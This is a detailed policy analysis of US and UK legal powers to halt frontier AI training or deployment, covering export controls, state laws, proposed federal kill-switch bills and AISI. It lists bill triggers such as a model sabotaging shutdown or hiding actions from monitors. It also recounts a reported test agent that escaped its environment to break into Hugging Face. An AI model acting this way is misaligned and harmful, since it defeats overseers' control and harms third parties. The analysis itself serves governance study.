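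The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can refuse a chip export licence without showing that a particular model would be dangerous. For about three years, it refused applications for China by default. In January, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed this to case-by-case review for some chips, including Nvidia's H200. The government can therefore adjust how much computing power Chinese developers get without asking Congress. An exporter that ships without a licence risks the same penalties Anthropic faced in June.

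The licence requirement depends on where a company has its headquarters, so it also covers a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia. Some exporters may have doubted this after May 2025, when the Trump administration stopped enforcing a broader set of chip rules. Quartz (2026) describes questions about whether Chinese AI companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said the requirement was older than the broader rules and still applied.

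### How renting avoided the controls

A Chinese developer could also rent chips. A Malaysian company could import them without breaking the rules on Chinese buyers, and engineers in Beijing could use them over the internet. When training finished, the engineers could copy the model weights to China and leave the chips in Malaysia.

BIS had accepted this for years. In opinions issued in 2009 and 2014, the bureau treated computing capacity supplied over a network as outside the export regulations, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Both belong to the line of opinions that would have helped Anthropic in June.

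### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of this gap with an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. According to a BIS press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. It requires a licence to export or transfer a chip if the data centre that receives it will supply a large amount of computing to certain customers. The rule still does not treat renting out a chip as an export in itself.

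Those customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule applies only if the exporter has "knowledge" of the intended use. Under the export regulations, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, so an exporter cannot avoid the rule by declining to ask obvious questions.

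Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is roughly how many trillion operations it can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, scores about 15,800, so about 760 H100s reach the threshold. If each sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, they would need more than a year to reach the 10^25 operations at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk. The rule therefore applies to clusters far smaller than those that train frontier models.

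BIS adds together data centres that are networked to work as one, so a Chinese developer cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a run over several sites. If a data centre bought chips to serve other customers, its owner or operator must apply for a licence to switch them to Chinese customers. Data centres that were already supplying this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

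The table applies these provisions to an imaginary data centre in Japan.

| What the data centre does | Does the remote-access control require a licence? |
|---|---|
| Orders 2,000 H100s to rent to a Chinese AI company | Yes, and the exporter must apply |
| Bought 2,000 H100s for Japanese customers and now wants to rent them to the Chinese company | Yes, and the owner or operator must apply |
| Orders 2,000 H100s but will rent only 500 of them to Chinese companies | No, unless linked sites bring the total over the threshold |
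| Orders 2,000 H100s for a Chinese online shop that uses them only to recommend products | No, because commercial recommender systems are exempt |
| Orders 2,000 H100s to rent to an American AI company | No |

The exemption for recommender systems may be hard to police, because the same chips can train a language model. To detect a breach, BIS would need to know what the chips were running.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter files reports. In the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS says it will review applications for the new data-centre licence case by case. It also threatens to impose import restrictions and tighter chip controls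 on countries that tolerate evasion. These threats matter because BIS cannot easily inspect data centres in other countries.

Some data centre operators may dispute how the rule treats their past conduct. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable", and an operator that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions would have a good defence against any attempt to punish it for those rentals.

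### The Remote Access Security Act

The November rule appears not to cover data centres inside the United States, because when a Chinese company rents chips in Virginia, the chips do not cross a border or change hands within a foreign country. The Remote Access Security Act would address this more directly by giving BIS authority over remote access. Depending on its final wording, it could also strengthen the legal basis for an order like the one against Fable 5.

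The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, but it has not become law. Its best chance this year may be as part of the annual defence bill. Members of the Senate Banking Committee want to add a group of bills on chip sales to China to the defence bill, and on 3 December the committee's chair, Tim Scott, signalled support for them, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). It is unclear whether the Remote Access Security Act is in that group.

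### What the rule has done to Moonshot and Z.AI

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI usually releases a major model every six months. People familiar with the company expect this interval to grow to a year or more if Moonshot loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its competitor Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but one of the newspaper's sources said the new rule could delay the release to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

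These are forecasts by unnamed people, made a week after the rule took effect, and the one about Moonshot assumes that BIS grants no licences. Another reason for Z.AI's delay is that American companies have become better at preventing distillation, so Z.AI could learn less from their models' answers. The reports still suggest that the licence requirement can delay a foreign developer by months.

Cutting off a Chinese company's access to rented chips may not stop its training run. Chinese companies have other chips at home, including some from Huawei, and they can work on methods that need less computing. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model. Z.AI says GLM-5.4 performs as well as models about three times its size. According to The Business Times, data centres in Asia are approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand, so some of the computing that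 Moonshot loses may go to its American competitors.

### Why chip controls fail once weights are public

Training a model takes far more computing than running a copy of it. A model with 750 billion parameters, the size of the one underlying GLM-5.4, takes up about 750 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. About a dozen H100s can hold that and leave some memory for the work, while it takes about 760 to reach the November threshold. BIS could delay Moonshot's next model by a year, but if Moonshot then published the weights, anyone with a small cluster could run it the same day. The controls also do not keep American open-weight models from Chinese users, who can download them without importing anything.

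The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has tried to control model weights as well as chips. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, combined a worldwide licensing system for chips with a licence requirement for the weights of certain advanced closed models. Companies generally had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). The Trump administration abandoned the rule that month, and the November 2026 rule formally removed it, including the classification for weights. BIS could still use an "is informed" letter to stop a particular developer from sending closed weights abroad, but no general rule now requires a licence for them.

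### American developers need no permission

Developers in the United States do not need federal approval for a training run. They also do not have to notify the government before starting one, because President Biden's reporting order is no longer in force. Executive Order 14409 leaves them free to train without consulting the government. A court could well reject a Defense Production Act order whose real aim was to stop a run.

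BIS has some influence over where American companies train. A developer needs a licence to send advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates, for example. If BIS refuses, the developer can install them in Texas instead.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made two proposals that would give the government more power than this, neither of which is law. In a June essay, he called for binding regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. His November proposal also covered training. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and the government could block either activity if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes and supports both proposals, but warns that officials would have to make disputed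 judgements because the science of risk assessment is immature.

### Planning permission, electricity and moratoria

A new data centre needs several local approvals, each of which can be used to delay it. A city or county usually decides whether a company may build on a site. The electricity company has to connect the building to the grid, which can take years if it must first build power lines and substations. A developer that generates its own power with gas turbines needs an air-pollution permit.

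Some places have temporarily stopped accepting new data centres. St. Charles, a city in Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium in August 2025 after residents objected to a proposed project. A bill introduced in the New York State legislature in February 2026 proposed a three-year halt to permits for new data centres. The arguments for these measures are mostly about electricity bills, water, noise and land. An official who used one to stop a dangerous model would be stretching a planning power, and would have to give a planning reason that a court would accept.

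The larger problem is that a moratorium on construction would not affect data centres already in operation. Calder AI, the invented company in the Defense Production Act example, has 100,000 chips running in Ohio, and American zoning law generally lets a lawful existing use continue when the rules change. Even if Ohio refused to let Calder expand, the company could rent chips in another state or use its existing ones for longer. A widespread moratorium could limit the size of training runs in a few years, but it would also limit computing for hospitals, banks and everyone else.

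Some authorities can cut off a data centre's electricity for reasons unrelated to AI, which would stop a training run. A 2025 Texas law requires large new users such as data centres to be ready for grid operators to disconnect them during a severe power shortage. A pollution regulator can also act against generators that lack a permit. xAI ran gas turbines at its Memphis data centre before it had a permit, and the county health department could have tried to shut them down. Instead, the department issued a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025. In either case, the developer could resume the run once it had power again, and the authority would have no ground to object to the model itself.

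### The pause that Anthropic chose

The clearest recent example of an American company holding back a frontier training run did not involve any of these powers. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces his statement that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic can end the delay whenever it likes, and its competitors do not have to match it.

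Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, instead estimated how much the six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities. Lifland, writing for the group, gives a median of only two to three days, but thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress with many uncertain assumptions, and the group favours a much longer pause than Amodei does. But a small delay is plausible because Anthropic's research continues during the six weeks, so the training run can start in January with better methods than it would have had in November.

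Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Lifland estimates this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress. The waiting period is shorter than the pre-training delay but has a larger estimated effect, because it applies again with every new model and slows the research itself.

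## US state frontier-AI laws and the shutdown bills in Congress

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws specifically for frontier developers. These laws require companies to publish how they handle catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, but none lets a state official halt a training run or a release. Two bills in Congress would give a federal department that power, but neither was law at the start of December 2026. The bills drew attention after the June order against Anthropic.

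### What the three states enacted

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company assesses catastrophic risks, protects its model weights and decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

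Developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model, but they can do so when they release it, which leaves the state no time to react. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger. Every three months, large developers send the office a summary of the risks from internal use. California may therefore learn of a danger before release, but SB 53 gives it no power to act on the warning.

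New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows SB 53, but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for incident reports. The Paypers, a trade publication, reported in November that large developers could already register with the state. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. IAPP's *A view from DC* identifies independent audits as the law's main distinguishing feature. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An audit may show that a company has ignored its own framework, but it does not license a model.

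The penalties are small relative to the companies' revenue. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, which is about 18 hours of revenue for a company that brings in $500 million a year.

### The bans that dropped out

California and New York both came close to banning the release of dangerous models. The table compares the bills their legislatures first passed with the laws eventually enacted.

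| | SB 1047 (California, 2024) | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended | SB 53 (California, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| What the attorney general may seek under the law | Penalties and an injunction | Penalties and an injunction | Penalties | Penalties |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
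| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the training computation, then 30% | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |

SB 1047 would have gone furthest because some of its duties applied before training began. Before starting a run of more than 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol, protection against theft, and the ability to shut everything down, including the run. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have needed a way to cut off a customer's training. If a finished model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, the developer could not have released it or used it for anything except training and evaluation. The bill would also have required annual independent audits.

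Even so, the attorney general would have had to learn of the danger and persuade a judge to order a shutdown, because no California official could have ordered one alone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings.

Amendments also removed the ban in the RAISE Act before it could take effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislative leaders agreed to the changes, which replaced most of its text with language modelled on SB 53. Opponents of such bans argue that a developer cannot know in advance which risks a court will call unreasonable. Supporters can answer that negligence law has always required companies to make that judgement, although a jury usually makes it after an accident, with the benefit of hindsight.

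### What a state attorney general could still try

SB 53 prohibits large developers from violating their own frameworks. If a company's framework rules out releasing any model that gives serious help with making a pathogen, and the company releases one anyway, California's attorney general could sue for the $1 million penalty. To get the model taken down, the attorney general would probably turn to the state's unfair competition law, which lets courts issue injunctions against unlawful business practices, though nobody has tried to use it in this way against a frontier model.

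SB 53 lets a developer change its framework and publish the change, with its reasons, up to 30 days later. A company that wanted to release a model its framework prohibits could first remove the prohibition.

A developer would also argue that a state order exceeds the state's authority, because California cannot decide which models people in Texas may use. The Supreme Court allowed states considerable latitude in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the pigs were raised outside the state. A ban on offering a model to Californians would be easier to defend than a worldwide shutdown, though California could support the broader order by pointing out that OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters there.

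### Federal attempts to override the states

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. In December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still needed a judge to block the laws or Congress to override them. Congress can override, or preempt, state law because valid federal statutes take priority.

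The next attempt came in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says the suspension could have covered all three state frontier laws. In exchange, developers would have had federal duties on transparency, incident reports, whistleblowers and independent verification (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged that its preemption would make it do more harm than good.

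Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would permanently bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting, or transparency about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of laws the bill targets. Representative Scott Peters, a co-sponsor, argues in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte) that developers need uniform standards.

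The three areas that the bill reserves to the federal government do not clearly include a ban on releasing dangerous models. The bill would stop a state from requiring outside certification before release, because it lists such certification under audits. A state law that prohibited releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of mass casualties, as the first version of the RAISE Act did, might survive. Developers would argue that such a ban implies a duty to assess the risk, which the bill leaves to the federal government.

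Trahan changed her approach in November. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), her new outline would create "a federal floor", keeping state laws that protect people more and overriding weaker ones. New York's 72-hour deadline could probably stand under that rule, but California's 15-day deadline would be overridden if the federal one were shorter.

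### How the AI Kill Switch Act would work

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 23 July. It would require operators of the largest models to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off users and shut it down. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told Roll Call that no current law guarantees that operators can do this.

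The bill has two coverage tests. First, training must have taken computing that would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. At $2 per chip per hour, that buys 50 million chip-hours, or about 7 × 10^25 operations if each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 a second. That is a little below California's threshold today, but the number of operations $100 million buys will rise as computing gets cheaper. Second, the operator must offer the model to others through a hosted service or something similar, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

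Read literally, the revenue test would exclude newly released models, because it counts the previous year's revenue "from such technology" and a new model had none. It would have excluded Fable 5 when Anthropic launched it in June 2026. A court might instead count income from all of a company's covered models, which is closer to the sponsors' apparent aim. The Homeland Security Department would have to update both definitions by rule within 90 days and could fix the problem then.

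Operators would have 15 days to report a "covered incident". The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the cybersecurity agency CISA, could issue an order after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that such an incident had occurred. Four kinds count, all of them outside structured testing:

- the model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
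- it does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- it hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system
- it pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario

The last two require no minimum harm, so an AI office assistant that deleted a file to reach a goal nobody gave it could qualify. The department's response would have to be proportionate, however, and a brief slowdown or the suspension of one account might be enough.

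The trigger is also narrow because the model must already have misbehaved in use. If reliable tests showed that a model on sale could design a virus, the department could not shut it down on that basis alone. The order against Fable 5 would have been hard to justify under this bill, because the model was following the requests of Amazon's researchers and nobody had reported an attack.

An order would take effect without a hearing, and the company would have to comply as soon as practicable. It would have to keep the model weights, notify users where it could and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance, for instance by inspecting the site. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the department would have five days to answer. If the department did not answer, the request would be treated as refused. The company could also seek review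 in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no expiry date for an order.

After notice and a hearing, a company could face penalties of up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. A company with annual sales of $20 billion takes in about $55 million a day, so it might still earn more by keeping its main product on sale than by withdrawing it. But the Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction, and defying a judge would be much riskier.

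### The Hugging Face breach as a test case

The sponsors announced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) quotes Lieu describing the bill as a response to an advanced model that has "gone rogue". But the draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, which may explain why the text fits the breach so poorly.

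According to Roll Call, the autonomous agent that broke in combined one of OpenAI's GPT models with a model the company had not yet released. OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out complex cyberattacks and had prompted them to attempt advanced exploitation.

Homeland Security would have had trouble using H.R. 9917 in this case, because the bill excludes anything that happens within "red-teaming or other structured testing" and this began as a structured test. The government's best reply is that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment". The agent left that environment when it reached Hugging Face's servers, so the break-in arguably happened outside the test. That reading is sensible, but OpenAI could answer that the bill also exempts "other structured testing" and does not require such testing to stay contained.

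OpenAI could also argue that the agent was pursuing its assigned goal of exploiting computer systems and merely chose a target nobody intended. This argument is weak if the instructions confined the agent to the test, because attacking an outside company would then violate them.

The bill covers only systems that an operator offers to other people, so it would exempt the unreleased model, as well as training runs and models that a company uses only internally. The department might have been able to restrict the GPT model if OpenAI was already selling it and it met the revenue test, but that would have hurt ordinary customers while leaving OpenAI free to continue testing the unreleased half of the agent.

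Representative Suhas Subramanyam, another FRONTIER Act co-sponsor, wanted to address the breach by adding rules to the bill on keeping models contained, and he sought a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a U.S. House bill, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model, so the power it grants is the broader of the two. The table compares the bills as introduced.

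| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Trigger | An incident that has occurred | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| Stages | Models that a company offers to others | Development, deployment and internal use |
| Length of an order | No limit | Up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time |
| Cost of disobedience | Up to $20 million a day | Up to $10 million a day, and up to 10 years in prison if wilful |
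| Court | D.C. Circuit, soon after the order | Federal district court in Washington, normally after a final order |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger was too imminent. The order would take effect when the company received it. The company could request a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. Commerce would have to show the company its evidence and prove that it was adequate.

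A provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days. To continue the suspension, the Secretary would have to make a written finding, with reasons, and issue a final order lasting up to 90 days. Each renewal would require a new finding. The Secretary would have to withdraw the order as soon as the company met the order's conditions.

This power would fit Calder AI, the invented company training on 100,000 chips in Ohio, much better than the Defense Production Act, because it expressly covers development and does not require a foreign customer. Early in the run, Calder might object that it has not yet trained a frontier model, which the bill defines as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its chips would need about 29 days to reach that threshold. But the bill's definition of a frontier developer includes a company that has "initiated the training" of such a model, which suggests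 that the sponsors did not intend officials to wait until the threshold is crossed.

The Hugging Face breach would also fall more clearly within this bill, which covers tests of unreleased models and would require OpenAI to report a loss of control within 72 hours. A shutdown would still require evidence of a foreseeable and material risk that one incident would cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The break-in alone might not meet that standard, but a finding that the same agent could attack hospitals or banks probably would.

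The bill would also give the Secretary better information. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed independent organisation to assess them. If the organisation concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary. Large developers would also need a current disclosure statement on file before they could develop or operate a frontier model. This resembles a licence requirement, but Commerce would have no stated power to reject a complete statement, and the penalty for not filing would be only $10,000 a day.

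An order would cover modified versions of a model and, unless the order exempted them, later models trained largely on that model's outputs. It could stop an open-weight release before the weights were uploaded, but afterwards it would bind only the developer and anyone knowingly working with the developer.

The bill would take away other federal powers in return. Its emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A Defense Production Act order to stop Calder's run for that reason would be unenforceable. The effect on export controls is less certain, because Commerce could say it was keeping technology from foreign intelligence agencies rather than acting on catastrophic risk. The company would then have to show that the stated reason was incomplete.

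### Whether a model is speech

A shutdown law would have to satisfy the First Amendment if models or their answers count as protected speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are protected but argues that Congress should build speech protections into any licensing regime anyway.

The nearest precedents concern computer code. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals panel ruled that export licensing of encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before publication. The full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

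Model weights are harder to compare with a text because nobody writes them to communicate, and a person who reads billions of numbers learns almost nothing. But researchers do study weights, and publishing a model can be part of a scientific argument. A court might accept that weights are speech and still allow a restriction on what they do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), judges treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted the program's function.

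Courts have also not settled whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. Users may have a stronger claim than the company, since the First Amendment also protects the right to receive information. An order that shut off a model because it could carry out cyberattacks would be easier to defend than one based on its political answers.

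If a court did treat a release as speech, the FRONTIER Act's limits on judicial review would be a serious weakness. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film-licensing system and required the censor to go to court promptly or let the film be shown. The bill instead bars courts from reviewing Commerce's provisional order, which can last 45 days, until Commerce issues a final one. An exception preserves claims that "this section" of the bill, or the Secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. It doesn't clearly preserve a claim that a particular order violates the company's rights, although judges are reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims.

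The Kill Switch Act has no such bar, so a company could immediately ask the appeals court to suspend an order. That makes the Act safer on this point, though it has fewer protections inside the department.

### The hearing that due process requires

The Constitution also forbids the government to take property without due process, whether or not a model is speech. Due process usually requires notice and a hearing beforehand, but courts allow officials to act first in an emergency. The closest example may be *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), in which the Supreme Court upheld federal inspectors' power to close a mine immediately if it put the public in imminent danger. The Court stressed that the law set standards for the inspectors and gave mine owners a prompt hearing afterwards, with a decision on temporary relief within five days.

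Both bills follow parts of this pattern. The Kill Switch Act uses the same five-day period, but it lets the department refuse by staying silent, without explaining its decision or showing its evidence. The FRONTIER Act provides a real hearing, with the burden on the government, but the company might wait 40 days for the result. Such a delay matters more for a frontier model than for most products, because the model can lose much of its commercial value once a competitor releases a better one. A version of either bill that required a reasoned decision within a week would be much harder to challenge.

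### Who should hold the switch

Frazier and Klaassen (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that proposals for AI kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who would use the switch, what it would turn off and what would justify using it. The objection has some force against both bills.

The bills disagree on which department should be in charge. The FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Secretary to consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security, but the Secretary could ignore the advice. The Kill Switch Act would require Homeland Security to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules. It does not repeat that requirement for emergency orders, where a hasty shutdown could cut off a hospital or power company that depends on the model.

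The justification is also unclear in the FRONTIER Act. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk is a risk of harm, so the wording does not require the harm itself to be imminent. An official could argue that a model presents a risk today of an attack several years from now, which would leave "imminent" with little meaning. Congress could avoid this by requiring evidence that the harm might occur within a stated period.

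Dario Amodei draws a different conclusion from the danger of misuse. He proposes a power to block models, with protection against officials using it to favour one company over another. His company, Anthropic, has an interest in such protection after its disputes with the Pentagon and the Commerce Department, and in rules that its smaller rivals might struggle to meet. Neither interest makes his argument wrong, and the Center for American Progress raised the same concern about favouritism in the voluntary reviews.

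The FRONTIER Act would require Commerce to give reasons, publish its final orders and report to Congress, and a judge could cancel an arbitrary order. Before making a finding, the department would have to apply any methods the Secretary had published for assessing the danger, but the bill does not require it to publish any. Commerce could also issue an urgent provisional order without a technical assessment. It would not have to explain why a rival model with similar abilities could stay available, a question that was central to the dispute over Fable 5 in June.

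### Where the bills stand

Lieu's bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends, and that House Democrats elected him caucus chair on 18 November. As chair, he will help set the agenda when Democrats take control of the House in January.

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Trahan published the outline of the revised version on 19 November and promised the full text later, Targeted News Service reported, but the text had not appeared by 30 November. The revision may bring the two sponsors closer to agreement, because Lieu has said he would reject a bill that barred states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones. Lieu is also drafting a separate bill on testing, audits and disclosure.

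Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed going much further, with a permanent ban on superintelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Such proposals have some public support. In a September poll cited by Frazier, half of American adults wanted AI development paused.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then expires, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

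## The United Kingdom: testing without a veto, and emergency powers

The UK government tests frontier models before release through the AI Security Institute (AISI), but Parliament has never passed a law specifically for stopping one. Ministers who wanted to switch off a dangerous model would have to rely on general statutes about emergencies, company takeovers and harmful websites. In 2026, members of both Houses tried to add a shutdown power to a cybersecurity bill, and the government proposed an inspection power. The bill was still not law at the start of December.

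### What AISI can and cannot do

The government founded AISI in 2023, and more than 100 technical specialists now work there. They test new models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and try to get past the models' safeguards. Developers give them access by agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding with the government in 2025, but neither is legally binding. No statute gives AISI powers over companies, so it cannot demand a model, fine a developer that withholds one or delay a release after a bad test.

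In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that because AISI "is not a regulator", it has no guarantee of seeing a model before release or of hearing about an incident. If AISI thinks a model is dangerous and the developer disagrees, the developer's view prevails.

AISI also relies on the government to negotiate its access. Kanishka Narayan, the Minister for Artificial Intelligence, told Parliament on 12 October that the government had spent several weeks working with the laboratories and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. According to Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, the talks ran from a gathering of developers at Dumfries House in Scotland to the United Nations General Assembly in New York. AISI was by then testing the latest models, including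 Google's Gemini 4 Argon. If AISI had a legal right of access, a minister would not have needed to negotiate for it. The US government's part in the talks suggests that it has some influence over whether a British institute sees an American model.

Narayan also told developers that day, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system" (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). A company that ignored this appeal would break no law.

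There is a reasonable case for keeping AISI without a veto. Companies may share more, including versions of a model without safeguards, with a tester that cannot punish them. The committee credits voluntary cooperation with making AISI's work possible and wants to protect that cooperation. But AISI is part of the government, so its findings can reach ministers. If ministers could block a training run or deployment, a cautious developer would worry about sharing a model with AISI even if AISI had no say in the decision. American developers already face this problem with CAISI.

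The committee wants decisions about acceptable risk to rest with "Government, accountable to Parliament". This suggests that a minister would hold any veto and AISI would supply the evidence.

### The gaps listed in *Guardrails for growth*

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began its inquiry on 13 October by hearing former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who said they had left over safety concerns. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind responded the same day, followed by AISI and government officials, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee's report, published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements.

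The UK lacks statutory powers for model access and has too little control over training, containment and the use of models inside a company before release. A developer could train a frontier model in a British data centre, or use an unreleased one there, without notifying AISI. Under the heading "Power to stop", the committee identifies a lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment. It deals separately with the "irreversible release" of open weights, for which it asks for stronger safeguards. Parliament could therefore fill the "power to stop" gap without addressing training runs or open weights.

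The committee suggests that five kinds of measure may be needed together:

- targeted laws and regulations against known risks
- a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm
- a framework of digital rights, with remedies
- criminal offences for using models to cause harm
- international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety

It also asks the government for a strategy for how existing and new laws would fit together. Only the first of these could clearly include a power to block. A duty to prevent harm would make a developer answerable for a reckless release, but it would stop the release only if the statute also let a minister, regulator or court issue an order. The criminal offences would mainly affect users.

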